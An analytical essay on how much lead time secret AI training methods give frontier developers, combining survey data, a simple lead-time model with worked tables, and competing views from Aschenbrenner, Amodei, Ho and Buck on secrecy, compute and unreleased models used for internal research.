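The Yale executives rated a company's own research as the best way to learn about a rival's process (4.8), ahead of hiring the rival's researchers (4.0) and talking to its employees (3.6). This fits the AI cases in which followers found most of the recipe by experiment. The executives typically estimated that duplicating a rival's major unpatented process would take under a year in only 22 of 129 industries. For an ordinary unpatented process, the typical estimate was under a year in 74. AI methods have spread quickly by these standards, but the comparison is imperfect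 because a developer that copies one does not have to build a new factory.

Both surveys record managers' impressions. The Carnegie Mellon figures also count every innovation equally, though a company might keep only a tenth of its innovations secret and still earn most of its profit from that tenth. The surveys cover only what a lead is worth to its owner, which can differ from what it is worth to everyone else. In the economic model in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025), innovators rely on lead time to recover their investment, but slowing the spread of ideas to lengthen that lead makes society worse off.

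### How many months a secret buys

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year, a secret with a compute multiplier of m gives its owner a lead of

log m / log g years

for as long as the secret holds. This is how long a rival with the same chips would have to wait for general progress to make up for the missing technique.

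A value of 10 for g is plausible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. Multiplying this by the best-known estimate of improvement in methods, 2.7-fold a year, gives about 11. With g = 10, a secret that triples efficiency is worth 5.7 months.

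In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He guesses that methods improve about fourfold a year. That makes g 16 if compute also grows fourfold a year, or 4 if compute stops growing.

| Compute multiplier of the secret | Lead if g = 4 | Lead if g = 10 | Lead if g = 16 |
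|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 months | 1 month | 0.8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 5.7 months | 4.8 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months |

Suppose the threefold secret leaks after four months and rivals can use it immediately. The owner is 5.7 months ahead until the leak, and then the lead disappears. Rivals match the owner's launch model after four months instead of 5.7. With a twofold secret, they would have matched that model after 3.6 months anyway, so the leak would not affect the measured capability lag. If rivals need three months to train a new model, they won't have one that uses the leaked technique until month seven, so training time prolongs the owner's lead.

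A developer that keeps finding secrets can stay ahead even though each one leaks. Suppose it finds four a year, each with a multiplier of 1.25, and keeps each for six months. It then has two at any time, with a combined multiplier of 1.56, or a lead of 2.3 months. If it could keep each secret for a year, the lead would double to 4.7 months. These figures assume that rivals have no secrets, and if rivals have equally good ones, nobody gains a net lead.

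The outlook changes if a lead helps its owner make the next discovery. Let L be the lead in months, s the new lead that ordinary research adds each month, d the share of the lead that leaks away each month, and a the extra lead that each month of existing lead generates. Then

change in L per month = s + a·L − d·L

and, if a is smaller than d, the lead settles at s / (d − a). The four secrets a year add about 0.39 months of lead per month, and an average life of six months means that d is 1/6. With no feedback, the lead settles at the same 2.3 months as before. With a = 1/12, it doubles to 4.7 months, and with a = 1/7 it reaches 16 months. Once a is as large as d, the lead keeps growing.

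### Wider access and higher performance

When a technique spreads, followers don't necessarily get closer to the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect raises what every developer, including the leader, can achieve with a given budget.

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower spends $10 million. If both get a technique that triples efficiency, the follower can build a model that used to cost $30 million, but the leader's model also improves and the tenfold gap remains. With g = 10, that gap is worth 12 months. If only the leader has the technique, the gap is thirtyfold and worth 17.7 months. A leak would then shorten the lead by 5.7 months, to 12 months.

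The distinction depends on whether better performance is still useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains there mostly help followers. In financial trading, a very small advantage can win most of the profit. A lead of the same number of months can therefore be worth much more money in one market than in another. Pilz and colleagues offer a conceptual model and do not estimate the size of either effect. They also call the equal sharing in the basic version unrealistic, because leading developers now publish little and their advances reach others only through leaks, departing staff or parallel discovery.

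### The case for guarding methods like weapons secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claims for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, and expects developers to need further breakthroughs because they will run short of training text. Since the leading American companies no longer publish such work, he thinks their secrets could soon be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times the compute. With g = 10, that is a lead of one to two years. He wants developers to vet and monitor staff, divide them into closed groups and eventually work under government-level security.

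He thinks this is feasible because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough. His example is quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation.

The best reply is that security measures can't stop a rival from making the same discovery. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, independently developed similar ways to train reasoning models. The comparison with trading firms is also imperfect, because those firms don't sell competitors access to their strategies, whereas AI developers sell access to models whose outputs rivals can train on.

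Aschenbrenner expected open and closed models to diverge much more within a couple of years. Instead, open-weight models have stayed about four to ten months behind closed ones in most of the recent measurements. He could answer that developers never adopted the security he recommended. The measured lags can't rule out that explanation, because they don't separate leaks from independent work.

The same uncertainty affects his answer to the objection that security slows research. He argues that it is better to progress at 90% speed and keep the advantage than to lose all of it to theft. This is right if rivals only copy. In the earlier example, doubling how long each secret lasts while working at 90% speed would still raise the lead from 2.3 to 4.2 months. But if rivals make their own discoveries at full speed, the leader loses about half a month of its lead each year, which erases the gain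 in about four years.

### The case that chips matter more

Amodei puts much more weight on compute. He argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had been able to essentially replicate o1 with R1 because everyone was still spending very little on reinforcement learning. At that stage, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

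He also thought DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was roughly in line with the normal trend. If costs fall fourfold a year and V3 was about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, it should have cost an eighth as much as those models. On this view, American companies would achieve similar savings through their own research, without copying DeepSeek. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, as evidence that it had substantial resources as well as good ideas.

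Some commentators drew the opposite conclusion, that DeepSeek had shown developers don't need large numbers of the best chips. Gregory Allen rejected this in testimony to the US House science committee, pointing out that V3's reported cost left out hundreds of earlier experiments. A better objection to Amodei is that several companies went on matching closed models after the crossover point should have passed, and Kimi K3 reached Claude Opus 4.8's score on long computer tasks in 49 days. Amodei was also arguing for export controls that would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. Even so, his central point is compatible with short lags, since the followers that kept up were mostly companies with a lot of compute.

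Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough may spread quickly once others know it is possible, but he doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A copied technique would help those two companies catch up only if it helped them more than it helped Anthropic, and Anthropic can copy their published methods too.

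Distillation is the main difficulty for this argument, because it helps a follower much more than the leader whose outputs it copies. Kimi K2.5's record is consistent with Ho's guess of a severalfold saving. K2.5 had perhaps an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, so it should have been about 12½ months behind if g was 10. It was actually less than six months behind, so Moonshot made up for a roughly 3.5-fold shortfall in compute by some combination of distillation and better methods.

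### The case that few valuable secrets exist

Buck, at Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data, which leaves little of the gap for secret techniques to explain. He knows of exceptions, including the Chinchilla scaling laws and the training behind o1, but suspects there are fewer now. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which would mean that a company can have a valuable secret without knowing it.

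His estimate that inside access is worth two and a half months of foresight matches the median answer from the company staff he asked. But it measures how useful the information is to a well-connected safety researcher. An engineer trying to build a competing model might gain far more from the same access, for example by learning which settings keep a large training run stable. Distillation also makes the followers' algorithms look better than they are, and the MIT regression's estimate for OpenAI is too imprecise to settle the question.

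Of these positions, Buck's best fits the known cases, most of which involved ideas that several groups already had. A future breakthrough could produce Aschenbrenner's larger multipliers, but no well-documented secret has yet given a closed developer a one-to-two-year lead over all its rivals.

### Unreleased models as research tools

That could change if developers use their best models for research before anyone else has them. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that a company whose model speeds up its own research has a strong reason not to sell it, since customers would include competitors. Buck also expects a company with a secure lead to release less. Both arguments concern the feedback term a in the earlier model. Liberty (2026) describes the same issue in words in *Living One Model Ahead*, asking whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to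 rivals.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, coding agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 a day of agent time at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used over $7,000. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

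These figures don't mean that research is moving several times faster. Agents did little of the high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments, but they also had many more chips. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because compute and the work that is hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

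Liberty quotes a more direct claim from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release and said it had moved some plans forward by six months. But he was speaking of product plans, and he had a reason to praise a model his company had just begun to sell. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says the company runs hundreds of agents a day, and sometimes thousands, on maintenance that once would have taken dozens or hundreds of engineers. Such work frees staff for research but doesn't by itself produce new training methods.

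A model could produce a compute multiplier by writing faster software. Codex with Astra wrote software for OpenAI's own chip that ran selected parts of a language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. A 1.5-fold gain across all of a developer's training would be worth about two months, but the reported gain covers only some components.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much an unreleased AI model would have to speed up research for a developer's lead to sustain itself. In the example with four secrets a year, better methods contribute about 1.2 months of progress every three months, and growing compute contributes the rest. If a developer has a new AI model to itself for three months and it doubles the pace of research on methods, the developer gains an extra 1.2 months. To gain another full three months before release, the developer would have to improve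 its methods at about 3.6 times the normal pace. Its rivals would also have to gain nothing from their own unreleased models, which is unlikely for companies such as Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI's figures fall well short of showing such an acceleration, but they do show rapid change. Until June 2026, its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. If the trend continues, feedback from unreleased models could make a few months of secrecy much more valuable than past cases suggest. Keeping that lead would require protecting the model's weights as well as the training method. Delaney and Acharya note that a thief trying to reach the frontier would have to take an internal model while it was new. The thief could then use the model for research, as its owner does.
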